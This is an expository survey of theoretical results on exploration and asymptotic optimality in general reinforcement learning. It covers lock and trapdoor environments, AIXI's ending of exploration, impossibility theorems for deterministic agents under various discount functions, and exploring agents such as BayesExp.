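An exploring agent can also fail because it explores at the wrong times. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t may miss something that appears only at exponentially spaced steps. If those steps are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of them at which the agent ever explores is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Letting the probability fall more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because in some other computable environment the steps that matter are rarer still.

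### When exploration can end

The agent has to keep exploring in μ because the class of all computable environments contains a lock environment for every T. With a smaller class, it may be able to stop. Suppose the class contains only μ and the lock environments with T = 1, 2, …, 100. The agent can play "up" until step 100, then play one full burst of "down", and stay with "down" if the last "down" of the burst pays 1. Otherwise it is certainly in μ and can play "up" for the rest of time. From then on its gap is zero in all 101 environments, and it never explores again. With infinitely many locks, no burst rules out all of them, so the agent always needs another.

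Even with only a few possible environments, the agent may have to explore forever if they are stochastic. Take the two environments A and B from the discussion of beliefs. The right lever always gives 1/2, and the left lever gives 1 with probability 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. In B the agent should end up on the right lever. Suppose it has a positive chance in B of pulling the left lever only finitely often. Then some finite record of left pulls, say k of them, has a positive chance of being all the agent ever sees from that lever. Any record of k pulls is at least 2^(−k) times as probable in A as in B, so in A the agent also has a positive chance of abandoning the left lever for good. The left lever is better in A, so the gap tends to 1/6 on those runs. To avoid this, the agent must keep pulling the left lever forever in B, though single pulls are enough here.

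### The Bayesian agent that stops

These results were especially surprising in the case of AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of all computable environments, with a prior that gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. It has no separate rule for exploring, and tries an action whenever it expects the chance of learning something useful to be worth more than the reward it gives up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI can still do badly in particular environments.

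Hutter conjectured in his 2004 book on universal artificial intelligence that AIXI meets the weak criterion in all computable stochastic environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 and returned to the subject in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). The refutation applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, and it works because the agent eventually stops exploring.

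Cohen and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Action 0 always pays 1/2. In environment ν_i, action 1 pays 0 before step i and 1 from step i on, and in ν_∞ it always pays 0. The prior weight of ν_∞ is 1/2, the weight of ν_i is 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)), the steps are numbered from 0 and γ = 0.9. At step 0 the agent gives probability 1/4 to ν_0, where action 1 pays at once. Trying it there and reverting to action 0 if it fails is worth

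0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is better than the 0.5 from never trying. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore explores early on.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out ν_0 to ν_100, and the posterior weight of ν_∞ rises to 102/103. Even if the agent assumes that in every other remaining environment the next trial would bring reward 1 for ever, another trial at any later step is worth at most

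(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the true environment is ν_200, the agent will get 1/2 per step forever when it could get 1. By the same bound, one failed trial at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration.

The result in this example depends on a convenient prior, but Leike's version of Orseau's proof works for any prior that gives every computable environment positive weight. It uses an environment in which staying put pays 1/2 and exploring leads down a corridor of unrewarded steps before the agent gets back. If the agent enters at time t, the corridor is H_t(1/t) steps long, so the steps after it carry at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is 66 steps long at time 1,000 and 132 steps long at time one million.

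Let w be the prior weight of the corridor environment. This environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below w while the agent is interacting with it. Whenever the agent is outside the corridor it could stay put, so by its own beliefs the best policy, which is the one it follows, is worth at least w/2. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy also converges to the true value, because it keeps seeing the consequences of that policy. If it entered the corridor infinitely often, the true value at those moments would be at most 1/t, so its estimate at those moments would go to zero. This contradicts the lower bound of w/2, so the agent enters only finitely often. With w = 0.01, for example, the bound is 0.005, and entering the corridor after step 200 is worth less than that.

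If an agent stops exploring, it may be in an environment that it couldn't distinguish from the one it expected before its last exploration, but that rewards the exploratory action afterwards. Leike shows that the agent's value in that environment is exactly 1/2 below the optimal value at every later step, so all three criteria fail.

Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent learns accurately what its own policy yields and stops learning what other policies would have yielded. *From AGI to ASI* likewise notes that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment, though that certainty may be mistaken.

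A bad prior can prevent exploration. Leike constructs priors that put most of their weight on environments in which any departure from some chosen policy leads to reward 0 forever. A Bayesian agent with such a prior follows the chosen policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a small threshold, so it never tests whether departing would lead to reward 0. In a bit-prediction task, such a prior can keep the agent on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing. More generally, Leike argues that a Bayesian agent may keep the bias of its prior indefinitely.

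Whether stopping is a fault is open to dispute. Orseau (2013) argues that AIXI's behaviour is suboptimal in a certain sense but still the most rational. An agent that has tried an action a hundred times without success seems to have good reason to stop trying it, and stopping loses reward only in environments that the agent considers very unlikely. The asymptotic criteria ignore how unlikely these environments are, so ν_200 counts as much as ν_∞, and so does ν_i for i equal to a trillion.

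### Traps

An agent that meets any of those criteria can do itself lasting harm by exploring. In a trapdoor version of the lock environment, a full burst of "down" begun at or after T leads to reward 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. This environment gives the same rewards as μ until the burst is complete. The agent completes infinitely many full bursts in μ with probability 1, so it also completes one in the trapdoor environment with probability 1, and its value drops from about 1/2 to 0.

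An agent that falls into the trap still meets all three criteria in that environment, because its gap is 0 from then on. The agent that always plays "up" collects 1/2 forever in the same environment and also has a gap of 0, but it fails in the lock environment, where its gap never closes. The criteria count a missed unlimited reward against an agent forever, but they stop counting an unlimited loss once the agent is in the trap.

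The agent can't tell the lock from the trapdoor until the burst is over. Even if it believed the trapdoor was a thousand times as likely as the lock, the criteria would still require the burst.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues extend this from one artificial trap to almost anything that can happen to an agent. Their theorem concerns events, which are sets of infinite histories. "The agent gets destroyed" is an event if there is a fact about which histories count as destruction. They deliberately leave destruction undefined. One could say that an agent is destroyed if all its future rewards are 0, or if its observations no longer depend on its actions. Any such definition is open to objections, such as that the agent might have arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere, but the theorem holds for every event, so the choice of definition doesn't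 matter.

The theorem also needs a notion of opportunity. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a computable deterministic policy,
- a set of histories, called a context, that a Turing machine can recognise and that occurs infinitely often,
- a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0,

such that following the policy for k steps from the context would cause the event with probability at least ε. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible, and the agent will no longer have recognisable, repeated opportunities to bring it about. Applied to destruction, the paper calls an agent in this position incapacitated. The word fits a robot or a person better than a chess program, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Their reasoning is that an advanced agent acting in the real world normally could destroy itself, so that losing every chance of doing so means losing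 a great deal else. They mention that in mental hospitals even a pen gives people this capacity.

The true environment is assumed to contain no heaven, meaning that the value of the agent's position eventually stays below some bound less than 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, so long as such rewards don't fill most of its effective horizon. This is a mild assumption for anything like the real world. Under it, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, so the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

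The proof generalises the lock example. Choose any computable policy, any recognisable context that keeps occurring, and a number of steps m. Suppose the agent follows the policy for m steps from the context only finitely often, say n times. A second computable environment matches the true one until the agent has done this n + 1 times, then gives reward 1 forever. The agent's history is consistent with both environments. After the nth time, whenever the agent has followed the policy for m − 1 steps, one more step would be worth 1 in the second environment, but the agent stops and gets a value bounded below 1. If this happened infinitely often, the agent would fail the strong criterion there. Cohen and colleagues show by induction on m, starting from a single step, that it would happen infinitely often, so the agent must in fact follow the policy for m steps infinitely often. They call this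 the "Try Everything" lemma. The proof assumes no heaven because an agent whose value is already near 1 has nothing to gain from the second environment.

If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent tries the policy that risks it infinitely many times, and each attempt has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent. The probability of surviving n non-overlapping attempts is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, it is at most about 0.7% after 500 attempts.

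The lemma is stronger than the argument from the lock environment. In μ with γ = 0.9, a strongly optimal agent must play bursts of eight, eighty and eight thousand "downs" infinitely often, although none of these would be worth starting. This follows by induction. An agent that has just played seven "downs" is one step from a possible heaven, and it would violate the strong criterion if it always turned back there.

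Cohen and colleagues also state a theorem for the weak criterion, which requires the context to take up a positive share of all time steps. When the horizon is bounded, this version appears to need an extra condition. Under the weak criterion, turning back after seven "downs" does not count in the limit if the agent is rarely in that position. From an ordinary position, a burst of eight is worth at most 0.48, against 0.5 from "up". By the definitions alone, then, an agent could refuse ever to play eight "downs" in a row in μ and still meet the weak criterion, and an accident that takes eight such steps would stay within its reach but never happen. The same reasoning applies to the in-mean criterion, which the two theorems do not cover. Accidents that take few enough steps remain unavoidable under all three criteria, as the trapdoor shows, and if the horizon grows without limit, every fixed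 number of steps eventually becomes few enough.

In practice the distinction may matter little. Cohen and colleagues say that the three best-known agents that are asymptotically optimal in general environments all try everything, even where there is a heaven, and that exploring this way gets them all destroyed or incapacitated. They therefore think it is reasonable for AIXI to give up exploring. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something enormous.

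Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues consider their own result more serious because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement. They propose a remedy called Mentee, an agent that explores by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose its actions, with a probability that goes to zero over time. If the horizon is bounded, Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, but a wrong prediction may still lead it to destroy itself when it is not exploring.

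## When the cost of exploring rules a criterion out

An agent that meets any of the three criteria in every computable environment must keep exploring in full bursts forever, even in environments where exploring never helps. Each burst loses reward and temporarily widens the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value. If late bursts do as much damage as early ones, and the criterion does not allow that much damage, the agent fails whether it keeps exploring or stops.

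Lattimore and Hutter proved two negative results in this way. No deterministic agent meets the strong criterion, whatever computable discount function it uses. Under one particular discount function, which makes the agent look further ahead as it ages, no deterministic agent meets even the weak criterion. Both results cover agents that no computer could run. (The same theorem has a separate part on computable agents, which rests on a different kind of environment.)

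### The strong criterion

Take a deterministic agent that is about to begin a full burst in μ, where the best policy, always playing "up", has value 1/2. It will get 0 on more than a quarter of the remaining weight and at most 1/2 on the rest, so

value < 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8, and gap > 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8

The gap is at least 0.136 with γ = 0.9, where a full burst holds 27.1% of the weight, and at least 0.126 with γ = 0.99, where it holds 25.3%.

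The bound of 1/8 does not depend on the time. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 plays "up" for a very long time, begins a full burst at step one million, and then returns to "up". Ten steps before the burst, its gap is already 0.047 because the gap includes the coming loss. The gap rises to 0.136 as the burst begins, falls to 0.095 and then 0.05 as the agent plays the "downs", and is close to 0 once the burst is over. The gap would rise and fall by the same amounts if the burst began at step one billion.

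If the agent makes infinitely many bursts, however widely spaced, the gap returns to at least 1/8 infinitely often and the agent fails in μ. If it makes only finitely many, it fails in a lock environment that opens after the last burst, where its gap never again falls below 1/4.

A deterministic agent also fails the in-mean criterion, which, as Leike notes, coincides with the strong one when nothing is random. Such an agent might still achieve the weak criterion, but neither of the other two.

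The result holds for any class of environments that contains μ and its locks, because the proof uses no others. Under geometric discounting these are simple machines. With γ = 0.9, the lock for a given T needs only T + 3 states: a counter that runs until T, a count of how many "downs" the agent has played in a row, and a final state in which the lock is open. Limiting the class to deterministic environments with finitely many hidden states would therefore not avoid the result. A richer set of actions or observations would not avoid it either, since Lattimore and Hutter note that their negative results also hold if these sets are countably infinite.

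### Why the agent has to be deterministic

The bound of 1/8 assumes that an agent about to begin a burst is certain to finish it. This is true of a deterministic agent in μ, because it has only one possible future. If the agent instead chooses randomly and independently at each step, its value is an average over many possible futures. With γ = 0.9, an agent that plays "down" with probability 1% at each step has a gap of 0.005 at every moment, even just before it happens to play "down" three times in a row.

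The coin tosses must be truly random. A program that takes its "random" choices from a seeded generator, or from the digits of some number, is a deterministic policy, so the theorem applies to it.

Lattimore and Hutter's abstract states that "no agent can satisfy the strong version", but their definitions cover only deterministic policies, so the theorem shows only that no deterministic agent can do it. Later work states this restriction, and Leike says that it is important to emphasise it. Leike and colleagues also limit the result to deterministic policies, and they attribute the impossibility to the need to explore infinitely often and for long stretches of time. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise writes that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal. The question stayed open for randomising policies until 2019, when Cohen and colleagues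 presented an agent that succeeds if its horizon is bounded.

Lattimore and Hutter's remark that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring is literally true of a deterministic agent in μ under geometric discounting. Each "down" creates a gap of (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9, so the agent can play "down" only finitely often. If the horizon grows without limit, the gap from a single "down" shrinks, and the agent may keep playing one occasionally. It still has to give up full bursts, and without them it will never open a lock.

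### Why the discount function has to be computable

The lock environment has to recognise a full burst, so its program must compute how long a full burst is at each time. It can do this if the discount function is computable. Otherwise the lock environment may not be computable, and an agent that fails in it could still succeed in every computable environment.

The proof uses a computable rule for the burst lengths, which is a slightly weaker assumption than a computable discount function. Under geometric discounting, a full burst always has the same length, for example three steps, so the program only needs to contain that number. The result therefore holds even if γ is uncomputable.

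Lattimore and Hutter think it likely that some incomputable discount functions allow strongly optimal policies, but they expect them to be pathological and unrealistic. The well-known discount functions are all computable, and the one exception they mention is Hutter's suggestion to give step t the weight 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t. A step with a short description, such as step one million, would then count for more than most of its neighbours. Proving the theorem for a larger class of discount functions was the first open question on their list.

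### What a burst costs over a lifetime

Under the weak criterion, the agent's average gap must go to zero, so the size of the gap at any one moment matters less than how long it lasts. With γ = 0.9, each late "down" in μ adds just under 1/2 to the sum of the agent's gaps, so a full burst of three adds about 1.5. A burst adds the same amount at step one billion as at step one thousand, but the average is then taken over a million times as many steps.

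For example, suppose an agent begins a full burst at every power of two, starting at step 2. By step one million it has begun 19 bursts, which together add about 28 to the sum, so the average gap is about 0.00003.

A deterministic agent with a bounded horizon can therefore explore forever and still meet the weak criterion. How much a burst of exploration harms the average depends on its length relative to the agent's age, so exploration is a problem only if the bursts have to grow as fast as the agent's age.

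### A horizon as long as the agent's past

Lattimore and Hutter's example uses the discount weights γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), which they chose partly because they are easy to work with. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so when the weights from step t on are added up, everything cancels except the first term:

Γ_t = (1/t − 1/(t+1)) + (1/(t+1) − 1/(t+2)) + … = 1/t

At step t, the share of the remaining weight that lies more than k steps ahead is t/(t + k), so half the remaining weight lies in the next t steps. That is the next 1,000 steps at step 1,000 and the next million at step one million. To cover 90% of the remaining weight, the agent has to look ahead nine times its age. A person who discounted like this from birth would, at 20, give the next 20 years as much weight as everything after them.

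The proof needs a new pair of environments, μ′ and ν′. In μ′, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/2 − ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. A full burst now means a run of "downs" that begins at some step n and lasts n steps, until step 2n, so that it covers exactly half the weight remaining at its start. (Lattimore and Hutter's burst is one step longer, which makes no difference in the limit.)

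Suppose a deterministic agent plays a full burst in μ′ beginning at step n. At any step t between n and 1.5n, the rest of the burst holds a share 1 − t/(2n) of the remaining weight, which is at least 1/4. The agent is certain to lose ε on that share, so its gap is at least ε/4. There are at least n/2 such steps, and by the end of the burst the agent has lived for fewer than 2n steps. Its average gap is then at least

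(n/2 · ε/4) / (2n) = ε/16

This bound is conservative because it ignores the second half of the burst and all the steps before the burst. Each "down" at step s lowers the value at the steps up to and including s by amounts that add up to ε/2, so a full burst adds nε/2 to the sum of the gaps. The average at the end of the burst is therefore about ε/4. The table compares the damage from one burst under the two kinds of discounting, with ε = 1/4, so "down" gives a reward of 1/4 in μ′.

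| Discounting and environment | Burst begins at step | Length in steps | Added to the sum of gaps | Average gap at the end, from this burst alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, in μ | 1,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.0015 |
| γ = 0.9, in μ | 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.0000015 |
| 1/(k(k+1)), in μ′ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 0.0625 |
| 1/(k(k+1)), in μ′ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 0.0625 |

The agent still fails the weak criterion in μ′ if the bursts are further apart. If it begins full bursts at steps 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and so on, its average gap falls to about 0.006 around step 45,000. The gap then rises as the next burst comes within the agent's horizon, and returns to 0.063 when that burst begins. The same rise happens before every later burst, so the average never converges to zero.

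### The lock for the weak criterion

A deterministic agent that meets the weak criterion in μ′ can therefore play only finitely many full bursts there. Let T be a step after the last one begins. The environment ν′ works as follows:

- Before step T, it is identical to μ′.
- From T on, "up" pays 1/2.
- From T on, "down" pays 1/2 − ε until the agent has completed a full burst begun at T or later.
- After such a burst, "down" pays 1.

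The second line of Lattimore and Hutter's printed definition mistakenly gives the reward of 1/2 to "down" instead of "up". Taken literally, this would swap the rewards of the two actions at step T, and the agent would notice at its next move. The calculations in their proof use the version above.

In ν′ the agent sees what it would have seen in μ′, takes the same actions, and never completes a burst after T. It gets at most 1/2 at every step. An agent that played "down" for ever from some step t ≥ T would get 1/2 − ε on the first half of the remaining weight and 1 on the second half, which is worth

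1/2 · (1/2 − ε) + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4 − ε/2

With ε = 1/4, as in the paper, this is 5/8. The agent's gap is then at least 1/8 at every step from T on, so its average gap cannot go to zero and the agent fails the weak criterion in ν′. Therefore no deterministic agent meets the criterion in both environments and in all the other locks of this kind.

Any ε strictly between 0 and 1/2 works. If ε were 0, the agent would lose no reward during bursts and could play them for ever. If ε were 1/2, so that "down" gave reward 0 as it does in μ, opening the lock would have value exactly 1/2, the same as playing "up", so the agent would lose nothing by ignoring the lock.

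Lattimore and Hutter find it surprising that an agent sometimes cannot explore enough to learn its environment without violating even a weak form of optimality. How much the exploration counts against the agent depends partly on how the gaps are averaged. The weak criterion weights every step equally, so a burst that doubles the agent's age always has a large effect on the average. If step t were instead weighted by 1/t, a full burst would add about 0.7ε to the weighted sum of the gaps whenever it came, while the total weight would grow like the logarithm of the agent's age. Sufficiently rare bursts would then have no lasting effect on the average. Lattimore and Hutter did not study this looser criterion, but they list finding a weaker, still useful one among the possible responses to their negative results.

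### How fast the horizon may grow

The weights 1/(k(k+1)) give a horizon that grows in proportion to time. Lattimore and Hutter believed that the proof would extend to every computable discount function whose horizon exceeds some fixed fraction of t infinitely often, though they expected the details to be messy. They also proved that an agent can meet the weak criterion under geometric discounting, and expected this result to extend without great difficulty to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of t. Neither extension would cover the cases in between, such as the weights e^(−√k)/√k, whose horizon grows like √t. They listed a complete classification of discount functions as an open problem.

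Most of that classification now exists. Lattimore took up the question again in his doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, and Leike reports two theorems from it.

If, for some ε, the ratio H_t(ε)/t does not go to zero, then no deterministic policy meets the weak criterion in all computable environments. This negative theorem is essentially the conjecture of 2011. The ratio only has to keep returning above some fixed positive level, for instance at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

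The positive theorem concerns BayesExp, an agent that alternates between exploring and exploiting. It meets the weak criterion if the horizon never shrinks over time and grows more slowly than t for every ε. The agent's definition includes a sequence of thresholds that must fall to zero slowly enough for the given horizon.

Among computable discount functions whose horizon never shrinks, the boundary therefore lies exactly between those whose horizon grows more slowly than time and those whose horizon does not. The table gives H_t(1/2), the number of steps that hold half the remaining weight, for four discount functions.

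| Discount weights | At step 1,000 | At step 1,000,000 | Can a deterministic agent meet the weak criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^k | 69 | 69 | yes |
| e^(−√k)/√k | about 45 | about 1,390 | yes |
| 1/k³ | about 414 | about 414,000 | no |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | no |

The weights 1/k³ fall much faster than 1/(k(k+1)), but this only reduces the horizon from 100% of the agent's age to 41%. Leike's list of discount functions shows that for every power k^(−β) with β above 1, the horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age t. The agent is extremely far-sighted when β is just above 1. With β = 1.1, half the remaining weight lies more than a thousand times the agent's current age ahead.

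Just inside the boundary, an agent can succeed, but only if its bursts of exploration are very rare. If the horizon grows like t/ln t, the share of the agent's age taken up by a burst one horizon long goes to zero slowly, from about 7% at step one million to about 0.4% at step 10^100.

The two theorems don't cover horizons that grow more slowly than time but sometimes shrink, which can happen if the discount weights rise and fall irregularly. Of the discount functions Leike lists, only the fixed horizon, which gives no weight to steps after some last step m, has an effective horizon that shrinks. An agent with that discount function has nothing to gain or lose after step m, so the function isn't relevant to the long-run criteria.

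In the class of all computable environments, looking further ahead makes the criterion harder to meet, because for every horizon there are locks that take about that long to open. No fixed number of exploratory steps is enough, so the agent's exploration has to grow along with its horizon. By contrast, a growing horizon helps in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, as Hutter's self-optimising policies show, because there a fixed number of exploratory steps is enough for any desired accuracy.

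Giving up discounting does not avoid the problem either. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting, in a class containing only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. They report that all their negative results still hold in this setting, but their positive result for the weak criterion no longer does. They regret this because they see the choice of a discount function as a major philosophical challenge.

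Leike stresses that the negative theorem in Lattimore's thesis, like the original result for 1/(k(k+1)), applies only to deterministic policies. The bound on the average gap assumes that an agent halfway through a burst is certain to complete it, which need not be true of an agent that randomises. Leike's own randomising agent meets the in-mean criterion under any discount function, but he leaves open whether it also meets the weak criterion.

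## Building an agent that meets the weak criterion

When the horizon is bounded, rare bursts of exploration add almost nothing to an agent's average gap. Lattimore and Hutter used this to construct an agent that, under geometric discounting, meets the weak criterion in every deterministic computable environment. The agent acts on one model of its environment at a time and occasionally acts at random, which may show that the model is wrong.

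### The rule

Put all deterministic computable environments in a list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, …, in any order. An environment on the list is consistent with a history if it would have returned exactly the observations and rewards in that history. At each step n the agent does the following:

- With probability 1/n it begins a burst, which lasts from step n to step n + log n.
- During a burst it picks its actions by tossing a fair coin. (The construction assumes two actions, but any finite number works.)
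- Outside bursts it takes the action that would be optimal if the first consistent environment on the list were the true one.

With natural logarithms, a burst that begins at step 1,000 lasts 7 steps and one that begins at step 1,000,000 lasts 14. Over the first million steps, the expected number of bursts is the sum of 1/n, or about 14, and the expected number of exploratory steps is the sum of (log n)/n, or about 95. No program can carry out the search for the first consistent environment, a problem discussed in a later section.

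Suppose, for example, that γ = 0.9, the lock can open from step 1,000 on, and the agent's model is the environment μ, which has no lock. Outside bursts the agent plays "up" and collects 1/2. Any burst after step 1,000 is at least 7 steps long, and 7 coin tosses contain three "downs" in a row with probability 47/128, or 37%. The agent therefore has a better than even chance of opening the lock by step 10,000. If the lock opens, the reward of 1 contradicts μ, and the agent moves on to the next consistent environment on its list.

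### Why the average gap goes to zero

The proof first shows that, from some step on, the agent keeps a single model ν forever. Once the history contradicts an environment, that environment stays contradicted, so the agent only moves down its list of models. It never moves past the true environment μ, because the history can't contradict μ. If μ is number 500 on the list, for example, the agent changes its model at most 499 times.

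This final model only has to agree with everything the agent ever sees, so it may differ from μ. The main part of the proof shows that the errors in ν do not reduce the agent's reward much on average.

Let the loss at time t be the value that the agent would give up in μ by following ν's optimal policy from then on instead of μ's. Suppose, for contradiction, that the average loss keeps returning to 0.4. Then there are infinitely many checkpoints n at which the average over the first n steps is above 0.2. Losses are at most 1, so more than 10% of the first n steps are high-loss steps, with a loss of at least 0.1. We can choose the checkpoints so that each is at least 20 times the one before. The steps up to the previous checkpoint are then at most 5% of the first n, so at least 5% of the first n are high-loss steps that come after it. The agent begins a burst at each of these with probability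 at least 1/n, which adds at least 0.05 to the expected number of bursts that begin at high-loss steps. Since there are infinitely many checkpoints, this expected number is infinite, and because the coin tosses are independent, infinitely many bursts begin at high-loss steps with probability 1.

The rate 1/n is close to the lowest that works. If the agent began a burst with probability 1/(n log n) instead, a checkpoint at n would contribute only about 0.05/log n. The moments of large loss could lie in stretches so far apart that these contributions had a finite sum, and the agent might then never explore at the right time again.

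A burst that begins when ν's optimal policy does worse in μ than μ's optimal policy has some chance of contradicting ν. With γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps determine a policy's value to within 0.1. Suppose ν correctly predicts the next 22 steps under both policies. Then each policy's value in ν is within 0.1 of its value in μ. Since ν's optimal policy is at least as good as μ's in ν, it can be at most 0.2 worse in μ. A loss above 0.2 therefore means that at least one of the two sequences of 22 actions would produce an observation or reward that is impossible in ν. Smaller losses require a longer sequence, but its length does not depend on t.

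Lattimore and Hutter's lemma on this point covers only the actions of μ's optimal policy, so it omits the case in which ν's predictions are wrong only for the actions of ν's own optimal policy. The theorem still holds, because a random burst is as likely to play one policy's action sequence as the other's.

Whatever the sequence is, the agent plays it with the same positive probability in each sufficiently long burst. Over infinitely many bursts, the agent plays it at least once with probability 1, and the result contradicts ν. But ν was the final model, which nothing contradicts, so the assumption of a lasting average loss must be false. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.4.

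We still need to bound how many steps the exploration bursts affect. If the agent doesn't explore in the next 22 steps, it acts as ν's optimal policy does for a whole horizon, so its value is within 0.1 of that policy's. A burst can break this guarantee only during its own steps and the 22 steps before it. Over the first million steps, this affects about 410 steps on average, or 0.04%. The expected number of affected steps up to step n grows only like the square of log n, so their share goes to zero with probability 1. Shrinking the tolerance of 0.1 towards zero completes the proof.

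### How long it can take

The constants in this proof are enormous. Lattimore and Hutter count the steps from t to t + h, where h is the required horizon, so all h + 1 two-way choices in a burst have to be right.

| Tolerance, with γ = 0.9 | Required horizon h | First step at which a burst is long enough | Chance that one such burst succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 steps | about 1,100 | 1 in 256 |
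| 0.1 | 22 steps | about 3.6 billion | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 0.01 | 44 steps | about 1.3 × 10^19 | 1 in 35 trillion |

For a tolerance of 0.1, no burst is long enough before step 3.6 billion. After that, the agent needs about 8 million bursts for the expected number of successes to reach 1. Because it begins a burst at step n with probability 1/n, this happens only around step 10^3,600,000. That estimate is too high, since the right sequence may also begin in the middle of a long burst. Counting those chances lowers it to about 10^1,800, which is still far beyond any realistic time span.

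These figures are for the hardest environments, where only one sequence of actions reveals the error. In the lock environment, three "downs" are enough, and the agent finds them quickly. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Why the bursts must lengthen

Suppose the agent capped its bursts at 22 steps. Take an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 0.05, and "down" gives nothing until the agent has played it 25 times in a row and 1 from then on. Playing "down" forever has value 0.9^25, or about 0.072, so it is better than playing "up". But if 25 "downs" in a row only began to unlock the reward late in the agent's life, the agent would almost certainly never unlock it. Doing so would take two consecutive bursts, and the probability of that at step n is at most about 22/n², which has a finite sum over all n. The agent's value would then be 0.022 below optimal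 at almost every step forever.

If the cap is raised, the agent still fails on longer locks, though these are worth less. Exploring for log n steps solves this because log n eventually exceeds every fixed length, while (log n)/n still goes to zero. Any other length that grows without limit would also work, provided the fraction of time the agent spends exploring still goes to zero.

For horizons that grow like log t, Lattimore and Hutter proposed longer bursts and a different probability of starting one. These two changes seem not to be enough. If the right sequence at step t has length 2 log t, a fair coin produces it with probability 2^(−2 log t), which is t^(−1.39). The sum of these probabilities over all t is finite, and from step 1,000 on it is about 0.18, so an agent that tossed coins at every step would probably never hit on the sequence after step 1,000. When the horizon grows faster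 than the base-2 logarithm of t, the agent needs a better way than chance to choose its exploratory actions.

### What the agent may never learn

The 2011 agent meets neither the strong nor the in-mean criterion. Consider an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where "down" gives 1. Suppose μ comes before this environment on the agent's list. The agent can distinguish this environment from μ only by playing "down" at one of the special steps during a burst. If it has not done so by step 1,000, its chance of ever doing so is below 1%. It may therefore keep μ as its model for ever and lose 1/2 in reward at every power of two. With γ = 0.9, its gap is then at least 0.05 just before each of these steps, although its average gap still goes to zero.

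Lattimore and Hutter propose making the agent deterministic by replacing its coin tosses with fixed sequences that are Martin-Löf random, which means they pass every statistical test a program can carry out. The theorem still holds for this agent in every deterministic computable environment, but they describe the proof as delicate and warn that it may not extend to stochastic environments.

### Stochastic environments and information gain

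The rule "use the first consistent model" fails in a stochastic environment. If one model gives a lever a 2/3 chance of producing a reward and another gives it a 1/3 chance, no finite record of rewards rules out either model. An agent can instead weight models by their posterior probabilities, as AIXI does, but AIXI stops exploring. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter conjectured that AIXI with added bursts of exploration would meet the weak criterion, and they listed a proof as an open problem.

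Lattimore carried out this plan with BayesExp, which relies on information gain. The information gain from a stretch of experience measures how far the agent's posterior moves, as the relative entropy between the posterior after the experience and the posterior before it. The agent can calculate the expected gain of any policy in advance. If environments A and B from the discussion of beliefs each have posterior weight 1/2, one pull of the left lever moves one weight to 2/3 and the other to 1/3, for an expected gain of 0.057 (with natural logarithms). Pulling the right lever has an expected gain of 0, because both environments predict the same reward from it.

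Leike notes that an agent gets distracted by noise if it seeks a simpler measure, the unpredictability of the next observation. If the agent already knows that a lever pays out on a fair coin toss, every outcome is still unpredictable, but the agent learns nothing by pulling it.

BayesExp has a sequence of thresholds ε_1, ε_2, … that falls to zero. In Leike's account, the agent repeats the following rule:

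- Calculate the largest expected information gain that any policy offers over the next H_t(ε_t) steps.
- If it is above ε_t, follow the policy that offers it for all H_t(ε_t) steps.
- Otherwise, take one step of the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward.

The designer also has to choose the thresholds, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes needing such an exploration schedule as the drawback of obtaining weak asymptotic optimality.

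The rule changes the outcome in the example where action 0 always gives reward 1/2 and action 1 may begin to give reward 1 at some unknown step. After one failed trial at step 100, the Bayes-optimal agent stops trying action 1, but a much later trial would still have an expected information gain of up to 0.055. With the thresholds ε_t = 1/log t, BayesExp tries action 1 again at around step 90 million, when the threshold falls below 0.055, even though it expects to lose reward by doing so.

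### Why BayesExp succeeds

Cohen and colleagues outline the proof. One part deals with how much the agent loses by exploring, and the other with the quality of its beliefs when it is not exploring.

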